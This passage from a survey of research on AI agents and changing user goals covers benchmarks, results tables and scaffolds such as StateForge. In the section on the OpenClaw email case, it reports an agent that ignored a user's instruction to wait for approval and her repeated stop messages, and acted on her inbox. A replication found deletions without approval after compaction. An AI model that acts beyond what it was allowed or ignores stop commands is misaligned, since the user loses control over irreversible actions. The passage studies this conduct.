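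Staleness can make the better agent look worse because it counts only failed runs. In retail, it was 66% for the agent that never asked and 74% for the record-keeping agent, but the record-keeping agent failed less often. After a shift that changed the answer, the agent that never asked failed 67% of the time and the record-keeping agent 39%. Multiplying the two rates gives roughly 44 outdated submissions per 100 such runs for the agent that never asked (0.67 × 0.66) and 29 for the record-keeping agent (0.39 × 0.74).

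Newer models also benefited from asking questions. In retail, GPT-5.5 succeeded after 27% of these shifts when it never asked any, 55% when it asked them if unsure, and 74% with the record-keeping method.

Zhang and colleagues also examined 16,596 conversations with an unnamed deployed agent. They used two language models to look for signs that the user had to repair, revise or change the request. Where the models agreed, such signs appeared in 23.7% of conversations. This figure includes unclear first requests as well as changes of mind, so it does not show how often users change their goals.

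### Changing goals in customer service

In an earlier test, *AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, October 2025), the user usually announced the change. In each of its 315 customer-service tasks, a simulated user works through a list of goals. In one, a bank customer asks to unlock a card and then wants to dispute a $149.99 charge. The user moves to the next goal after a helpful answer, after four turns on the same goal, or when the agent asks if there is anything else.

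The benchmark has four measures:

- Task success is a weighted average of the actions taken (45%), compliance with the expected behaviour (30%) and the information given to the user (25%).
- Tool efficiency combines the share of tool calls that run successfully (60%) with the share that have valid inputs (40%).
- Redundancy is the share of tool calls that repeat a recent call or use the same tool too many times.
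- Recovery time counts the turns between a change of goal and the agent's acknowledgement, its first relevant tool call and the completion of the new goal.

If the user changes the goal at turn 10, and the agent acknowledges the change at turn 12, makes a relevant call at turn 13 and finishes at turn 15, the recovery times are 2, 3 and 5 turns.

The table shows task success by domain, in per cent.

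| Domain | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 51.3 | 57.5 | 47.4 |
| Airline | 62.2 | 65.1 | 47.0 |
| Retail | 56.5 | 79.6 | 58.0 |

Rana and colleagues count an agent as having recovered from a change if it acknowledges the change and does not transfer the user to a human, even if it never completes the new goal. On the newly written airline tasks, GPT-4o recovered from 92.2% of changes and Claude from 79.2%, but Claude's task success was higher, at 69.9% versus 59.5%. An agent can evidently acknowledge a new goal promptly and still handle it badly. On the new retail tasks, 89% of GPT-4o's tool calls were redundant.

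Many of these changes are new requests that leave the earlier work intact. The customer who disputes a charge still wants the card unlocked. In that task, the list of required actions includes checking the customer's identity and unlocking the card, but not filing the dispute. The largest part of the success score therefore does not measure whether the agent achieved the second goal. The models tested are also old by now.

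### When to ask, confirm or undo

*AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can tell when they need the user, since asking about everything wastes the user's time and never asking may mean spending their money on a guess. Its 516 tasks involve simulated versions of everyday apps such as Amazon and Spotify. The agent has to ask if a request is ambiguous, report back if it is impossible, and seek confirmation when a condition calls for it, such as a price increase. Some tasks combine these situations.

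Claude Opus 4.7 completed 48.6% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 completed 41.8%, counting only runs in which the agent also asked every necessary question. GPT-5.5 completed 78.1% when it had the user's answers from the start. Much of the difficulty therefore lay in getting and using those answers. Some agents never noticed that information was missing, while others noticed but made it up. Agents also asked vague questions or forgot the original requirements after the user replied.

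The same reasoning applies when the user changes a goal after the agent has acted. For example, if the user writes on Tuesday that she will travel a day later, the agent has to replan from the current state, which may include a paid ticket.

| Situation | What the agent should do |
|---|---|
| It has booked nothing, and the message is clear | Update the plan and continue |
| She might mean the outbound flight only, or both flights | Ask before booking anything |
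| It has booked a room with free cancellation | Find a room for the new dates, cancel the old one and tell her |
| The airline charges €60 to change the ticket | Tell her the fee and ask for confirmation |
| The ticket can't be changed or refunded | Say so, and ask whether to buy another ticket or keep the old date |

The order of the steps matters. If the agent cancels the old room first and then finds that the hotels are full, the user has nowhere to stay.

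The formula for reconsidering a plan, p × L > C, can also help an agent decide whether to ask the user a question. If there is a 15% chance that the agent has misunderstood which flights to move, and a wrong ticket would cost €120, the expected loss is €18, which justifies a question that takes the user a minute to answer. If the airline allows free cancellation for a day, a mistake might cause only €2 worth of trouble. The expected loss is then €0.30, so the agent can book the flight and tell the user what it assumed.

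### The OpenClaw email case

An agent can also break an instruction that the user never changed. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta's superintelligence lab, reported that OpenClaw, an open-source agent, had done this with her email.

 According to Tom's Hardware, the agent was already archiving old messages from other accounts when she asked it to look at another inbox.

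Yue published her request and screenshots of what followed. She had told the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". Simon Willison reproduced her explanation and described one screenshot. In it, Yue sends messages at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 PM telling the agent to stop, but it continues to run commands, one with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Goldman (2026) quotes Yue in Fortune as saying that she had to run to the computer. The same workflow had worked for weeks in a test inbox.

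The cause is less certain. Yue says her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and that the agent lost her instruction when it summarised its history. This is her own inference, but it is plausible because Anthropic warns that compaction can omit early instructions. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports another possibility. Yue had tried to delete every instruction telling the agent to "be proactive", but said she might have missed something and had not worked that part out.

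Goldman writes that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* says only that the agent reportedly tried to delete emails.

Losing the original instruction does not readily explain why the agent ignored three new ones. The new messages may not have reached the model in time. In Gaia2, for example, a message that arrives during a step has no effect until the next step. Or the agent may have received the messages and carried on anyway.

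Whatever the cause, Yue's limit depended on the model remembering and obeying a sentence in its context. A scaffold could enforce the limit itself by blocking every deletion until the user approves it. It could also provide a stop button that ends the running program without going through the model.

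## IntentFlux: how withdrawn instructions still affect the result

The agents in InterruptBench received one to three corrections while working on a website. Users may also change a request many times before the agent acts. By then, the conversation contains some instructions that still apply and others that the user has replaced or withdrawn.

IntentFlux, a benchmark from September 2026, tests whether agents can act on the instructions that still apply. *When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) introduces the benchmark and calls it intent drift when an outdated part of the request still influences the agent's answer or action.

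### From the first request to the final goals

IntentFlux treats a request as a set of goals, G, which the user can change in three ways:

add goal g: G ∪ {g}

delete goal g: G − {g}

replace goal g with h: (G − {g}) ∪ {h}

By the end of every conversation, the simulated user's goals match those of an existing task with an automatic grader, such as a programming or maths problem, so the original grader can score the result. Earlier in the conversation, the user states some values that they later replace and adds some conditions that they later withdraw. IntentFlux includes a withdrawn condition only if obeying it would change the grader's verdict.

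A version of the Lisbon trip shows how this works.

| What the user does | Edit | Goals now in force | What the agent concludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for the closest room to the venue on the 12th | First request | Closest room, the 12th | The hotel next door is best |
| Asks for breakfast | Add | Closest room, the 12th, breakfast | The hotel next door still fits |
| Sets a limit of €80 a night | Add | Closest room, the 12th, breakfast, under €80 | Only a guest house across the river fits, so she needs a ferry pass |
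| Moves the stay to the 13th | Replace | Closest room, the 13th, breakfast, under €80 | The guest house is free that night too |
| Drops the €80 limit | Delete | Closest room, the 13th, breakfast | The guest house and the ferry pass no longer make sense |

The user then asks for the answer without repeating the goals. The agent should switch back to the hotel next door if it has a room on the 13th. An agent that deletes the price limit from its notes can still fail if it keeps the conclusions it drew from that limit. A note that reads "guest house, ferry pass" doesn't show that those choices depended on a price.

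### Full-credit rates for eight models

The test's three difficulty levels allow up to one, three or five replaced values per goal and the same number of withdrawn conditions. The table shows the full-credit rate, the share of 125 tasks on which the model got the highest possible score. The first column shows results when the model received the final goals in a single message.

| Model | Single message | Easy | Medium | Hard |
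|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 64.0% | 44.8% | 31.2% | 19.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63.2% | 38.4% | 32.0% | 26.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 60.8% | 37.6% | 26.4% | 22.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.2% | 34.4% | 24.0% | 18.4% |
| HY3 | 59.2% | 32.8% | 30.4% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 59.2% | 28.8% | 24.0% | 23.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 58.4% | 36.8% | 37.6% | 20.0% |
| GLM 5.2 | 57.6% | 36.8% | 30.4% | 23.2% |

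Claude Opus 4.7 went from 74 solved tasks to 23. The scores in the first column are better than they look, because 42 of the 125 tasks ask for a summary or a description of a data table, and full credit on those is almost impossible to get. Gemini 3.5 Flash never got full credit on any of them. A model that solved only the other 83 tasks would score 66.4%, and Qwen3.6 Plus had nearly reached that score before the user started changing the request.

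The paper also reports mean scores, which run from 0 to 1 and include partial credit. On a larger set of 627 tasks, Gemini 3.5 Flash's mean score fell from 0.476 at the easy level to 0.384 at the hard level. But in the tool-use tasks, where the model has to write the correct function calls, the score rose from 0.657 to 0.705, a difference of five tasks out of 105. Changing instructions still reduced performance on tool use. On the 21 tool-use tasks in the main test, Gemini's success rate was 29 to 43 percentage points lower when the instructions changed during a conversation than when they came in a single message. A common mistake was to put the user's new value in the wrong field of a function call.

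### How much of the loss comes from longer conversations

Harder conversations are also longer: in the 627-task set, the average was 13 turns at the easy level and 37 at the hard level. To separate the effect of length from the effect of changes, the researchers gave Qwen3.5-122B the final goals at the start and then had the user confirm repeatedly that nothing had changed. The model's mean score was 0.778 with a single message, 0.734 in this long conversation without changes, and 0.469 in an equally long conversation with changes.

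The small drop to 0.734 comes entirely from maths, where the model solved six fewer of the 21 problems. It did no worse in maths when the goals changed, so the changes seem to have done no further harm there. In programming and database tasks, it did as well in a long conversation with unchanging goals as with a single message, but much worse when the goals changed.

The paper does not give the difficulty level used for the 0.469 figure. The scores for each type of task imply that the model got full credit on 50 of the 125 tasks (40%), compared with 28.8% at the easy level in the main test. The three figures from the length test can be compared with each other, but not directly with the main results.

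The length test states every goal in the first message, so it also leaves out another possible cause, which is that a changing conversation reveals some goals gradually. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured the two effects separately with a benchmark called Intent-Eval. In one of its 414 tasks, a chef buys 4 bags of onions weighing 50 pounds each, at $1.50 a pound, for a total of $300. Partway through, the user suggests 2 bags instead. The answer becomes $150 if the user then accepts the suggestion, but stays at $300 if the user rejects it.

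The table shows average accuracy for eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.

| How the model receives the task | Correct |
|---|---|
| Everything in one message | 91.7% |
| Details spread over several messages | 55.4% |
| The same, plus two neutral questions from the user | 51.0% |
| The same, plus a suggestion that the user accepts | 49.9% |
| The same, plus a suggestion that the user rejects | 47.4% |

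Revealing the details gradually caused by far the largest drop. A rejected suggestion caused a further drop of 8.1 percentage points, but two neutral questions caused a drop of 4.4, so the suggestion itself accounts for 3.6. The effect of rejected suggestions grows with repetition. In a smaller comparison of four models, accuracy fell by 20.8 points after four rejected suggestions and by 8.1 after four rounds of neutral questions. Much of the gap between 0.734 and 0.469 in IntentFlux may therefore come from the gradual disclosure of goals, and some from goals being replaced or withdrawn.

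### Whether the old instruction causes the error

A model may answer wrongly after an instruction is withdrawn without having followed that instruction. Chen and colleagues looked at answers that were correct without the suggestion and wrong with it. The rejected content appeared in 59.6% of these answers after a rejection, and the old requirement appeared in 31.0% after an acceptance. These figures include answers that only mention the old content in an explanation, so they may overstate how often it caused the error.

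In some cases the cause of the error is obvious. In one task, the model had to calculate how much more Jairus earns than Jenny if each completes 20 jobs, at $0.80 a job for Jairus and $0.50 for Jenny. The user suggested $0.90 for Jairus and then withdrew the suggestion. GPT-5.6 Luna used $0.90 anyway and answered $8 instead of $6.

Models handle some withdrawals much better. Zhu (2026), in *Dead text or binding clause?*, asked models to write a program with several extra, empty functions, then withdrew the request for one of them. A small model, Qwen3 8B, still wrote the unwanted function in 1.1% of cases when the user had asked for two extra functions and 40.3% when the user had asked for eight. Two stronger models, Qwen3 Max and Kimi K2.7 Code, never wrote it in about 600 runs each. Leaving out an empty function requires no other changes, whereas a different pay rate changes every later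 step of a calculation.

Average scores can hide the problem. *SpecPath* (2026) gave coding agents the same final requirements either directly or through a history of revisions. Average accuracy was almost the same, but in 35 of 100 cases where an agent succeeded with the direct version, it failed with at least one of the equivalent histories. Some of those failures may be due to chance, since each additional history gave the agent another opportunity to fail.

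### Six changes, and agents that ran out of tool calls

In an earlier study of longer tasks, *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (July 2026), Tack, Laban and Neville also built conversations backwards from tasks with known answers. Each conversation contained two new details, two revisions and two switches to a related task, such as from finding a restaurant to booking a table. The table shows percentage accuracy with a single message and after the six changes.

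| Model | Maths | Databases | Research questions | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 99.0 → 80.5 | 80.0 → 71.0 | 65.0 → 57.0 | 86.0 → 80.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.0 → 82.0 | 75.0 → 72.0 | 51.0 → 40.0 | 86.0 → 84.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 96.5 → 79.5 | 75.0 → 68.0 | 55.0 → 52.0 | 86.0 → 72.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.5 → 78.5 | 76.0 → 53.0 | 36.0 → 15.0 | 76.0 → 76.0 |
| GPT 5.1 | 98.0 → 82.0 | 72.0 → 66.0 | 49.0 → 34.0 | 72.0 → 0.0 |
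| Grok 4.20 | 97.5 → 79.5 | 75.0 → 67.0 | 50.0 → 33.0 | 84.0 → 0.0 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 95.5 → 73.5 | 61.0 → 56.0 | 17.0 → 5.0 | 56.0 → 0.0 |

The zeros on software tasks are weak evidence of whether those models understood the final request. Agents could make 100 tool calls after each user message, and several, including GPT 5.1, reached this limit. An agent that runs out of calls fails even if it knows what the user wants. Most calls searched or read files, and fewer than 4 in 100 ran or edited code. Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 were especially prone to reaching the limit, so Tack and colleagues gave them 200 calls. DeepSeek then did as well as it had with a single message. The others might also have scored above zero with a higher limit. GPT 5.5's loss on software was three of 50 tasks, which could be chance.

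Most of GPT 5.5's loss in maths came from the task switches. Its accuracy was 97.0% with two revisions alone, 87.5% with two switches alone and 80.5% with all six changes. GPT 5.1 also did worse after switches when researchers asked it to state the user's current request. It was right 96% of the time after two revisions and 82% after two switches. Replacing one number therefore seems much easier than carrying the right details over to a new task. The user never withdrew an instruction without replacing it in these conversations, so the study does not test cases like the deleted price limit in the Lisbon example.

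Conversation length did not explain the loss. GPT 5.1 scored 87.0% in maths after three changes over four turns, and 87.5% when three repeated messages extended the same conversation to seven turns. It scored 82.0% after six changes over seven turns.

The researchers tested several remedies. Letting GPT 5.1 reason before answering made almost no difference. Asking GPT 5.5 to list the relevant conditions before each answer helped somewhat in the database tasks. Repeating the user's complete current request at every turn helped more, raising accuracy after task switches from 65% to 75%. Accuracy with a single message was 80%. Fewer than 50 steps of reinforcement learning on maths conversations with changing requests raised the accuracy of a small model, Qwen3 4B, from 64% to 76% on such conversations, without reducing its accuracy on single messages.

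### What summaries keep and lose

Shortening the conversation to remove outdated parts made little difference in IntentFlux. At the medium level, Qwen3.5-122B averaged 0.367 with no aid, 0.354 with a scaffold that kept a rolling summary, and 0.392 with one that used compaction. A summary can keep both the old value and the new one without showing which applies. It can also keep a conclusion, such as the ferry pass, after the instruction behind it is gone.

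Deleting the old message has the same weakness. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) describes how a user's location can remain in later messages after the original message stating it is gone from the context.

Summaries also lose instructions that still apply. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the OpenClaw email case with a different agent, based on the open model gpt-oss-120b. The user asked it to suggest emails for deletion and wait for approval. Before compaction, the agent deleted nothing in 100 sessions. Afterwards, when the user told it to continue, it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had left out the instruction to wait. This supports but doesn't prove Summer Yue's explanation of what happened to her inbox.

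Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions to 13. In a wider set of tests, summaries kept 17% of such instructions on average. When Wang and colleagues used a separate program to extract the instructions and add them back after each summary, over 90% remained.

Many benchmarks would not reveal this problem. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) found in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* that more frequent compaction barely affected the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on long programming and research tasks. In those tasks the goal never changes, and the agent can reread its own files to recover what a summary left out. In real coding sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone about six times as often as instructions about what to build.

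### StateForge's list of current goals

The IntentFlux researchers built a scaffold called StateForge, which is unrelated to Fei and colleagues' training method of the same name. After each user message, a language model called the tracker updates a list of the user's current goals. The list separates what the user said from what the agent concluded. When the user withdraws or replaces a goal, the tracker removes that goal and any conclusions that depended on it. In the Lisbon example, it would delete the €80 limit, the guest house and the ferry pass.

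StateForge places the list just before the user's latest message and leaves the earlier conversation in the context. It also tracks the required format, and a final check can make the model answer again if the format is wrong.

The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-122B at the medium level.

| Help given to the model | Mean score | Full credit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.367 | 26.4% |
| Rolling summary | 0.354 | 25.6% |
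| Compaction | 0.392 | 29.6% |
| StateForge | 0.467 | 36.8% |
| The true final goals | 0.549 | – |
| Final goals in a single message, no earlier conversation | 0.778 | – |

StateForge recovered about a quarter of the drop from 0.778 to 0.367. Supplying the true final goals, which no real scaffold could do, recovered about 44% of it.

### Why the true goals are not enough

A perfect list of goals removes any doubt about what the user wants, but the context still contains the replaced values, the withdrawn conditions and the model's earlier answers. Repeating the complete request had a similar limit in Tack and colleagues' database tasks.

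In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) looked for an explanation in the internal activity of smaller models. When producing each word, a language model gives more weight to some parts of its context than to others, a process called attention. When Qwen2.5 7B wrongly answered with an old value, a simple classifier could usually still identify the current value from the model's internal activity. The model had the right information but gave more attention to the old values. Shifting its attention towards the current value corrected most of these errors without retraining.

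Old values can also affect the answer through later text. *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (2026) tested models on corrected statements, such as a meeting first given as Thursday and then corrected to Monday. In eight of nine models, the old day still influenced the answer. In six models, this influence remained when the researchers blocked the answer from drawing directly on the old statement. It disappeared only when they also blocked all the later text, including the correction, from drawing on that statement. This may be why a correct list at the end of a conversation does not cancel everything before it.

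Much larger models also do better without the history. Guo and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 logs of 2,048 operations, such as parcels moving between storage slots, and asked what a slot now contained. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly and Claude answered 18. Both got all 40 right when they received the final state. Answering from the logs also requires long calculations, so confusion with old values is not the only cause of the low scores.

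One solution is to remove the history. Zhu's scaffold, ReBIND, turns the requirements still in force into a new specification. With it, Qwen3 8B never wrote a withdrawn function in 2,968 runs, but 7% to 11% of its answers contained code that the grader could not read. Starting fresh might also lose useful work in a long task.

Repeating the final goals can keep the old conversation from lowering an agent's score. In a second part of IntentFlux, an agent used tools to complete tasks such as arranging deliveries. Its mean score was 0.697 when it got the final goals directly, 0.594 after a conversation in which the goals changed, and 0.720 when the user repeated the final goals at the end of such a conversation. The agent got full credit on 19% of tasks in all three cases, so the differences in mean score came from partial credit.

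### Whether the list itself causes the gain

Besides keeping a list, StateForge makes extra model calls, repeats the requirements shortly before the answer and checks the format. To find out which of these matters, the researchers compared it with two versions that recapped the conversation using the same number of model calls and the same token budget. The table shows mean scores from this separate run.

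| Version | Mean score |
|---|---|
| StateForge | 0.428 |
| StateForge without the final check | 0.393 |
| Neutral recap | 0.441 |
| Generic recap | 0.403 |
| The true final goals | 0.551 |

The neutral recap scored slightly higher than StateForge, and the generic one slightly lower. Both differences could easily be due to chance. The explicit list may still have an advantage too small to detect with 125 tasks, but the gain could equally come from having the model review the conversation before it answers. StateForge scored 0.039 lower than in the first comparison, and that drop is larger than the gap between StateForge and either recap. Scores were clearly higher with the true final goals than with StateForge, so a more accurate list would probably help.

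Zhu found stronger evidence for keeping a record of withdrawals. In a comparison with equal token budgets, Qwen3 8B could retry its program after an automatic check. When the check did not account for withdrawals, 25.0% of the final programs contained the unwanted function, compared with 2.5% when it did. With the fresh specification, none did. A one-sentence note that the user had withdrawn the requirement also worked better than an irrelevant note of similar length. These tests used requirements that a program can check exactly, which is harder to do for a preference such as wanting a quiet hotel.

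### Conclusions that should survive

A conclusion that depended on a withdrawn goal may still be supported by another goal, so an agent should check the remaining goals before discarding it. For example, if the user had also mentioned a dinner across the river, she would still need the ferry pass after dropping the price limit. Research on truth maintenance systems, which record the reasons for each belief, has addressed this problem since the 1970s.

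Language models often get this wrong. In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) asked ten open models to choose the candidate who had priority, or the one with the highest score if nobody did. All the models chose correctly at first. The researchers then withdrew the priority. The models were right 93.1% of the time when this meant that a different candidate should win, but only 46.7% of the time when the original candidate also had the highest score and should still win.

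Writing out brief reasoning raised the second figure to 74.5%. Instructions to review the remaining evidence helped much less, adding about three points on average across four kinds of task. The models had at most 32 billion parameters, so larger ones may do better.

### Training models to track goals

StateForge's tracker can be much smaller than the model that does the task. With Qwen3.5-122B doing the task, the mean score was 0.428 with a tracker of the same size and 0.399 with a 9-billion-parameter tracker, a difference that could be due to chance. With a 2-billion-parameter tracker, the mean score fell to 0.156, well below the 0.367 that the large model scored without a tracker in the earlier comparison. An inaccurate list of goals can evidently be worse than none, as a poor plan was for web agents.

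Training made the smallest tracker useful. Under a different test procedure, learning from a larger model's corrections raised its score from 0.266 to 0.445. The researchers also trained a 35-billion-parameter agent to track goals in its own reasoning, without a separate tracker. Its score in changing conversations rose from 0.296 to 0.461, while its score on single messages fell from 0.745 to 0.718.
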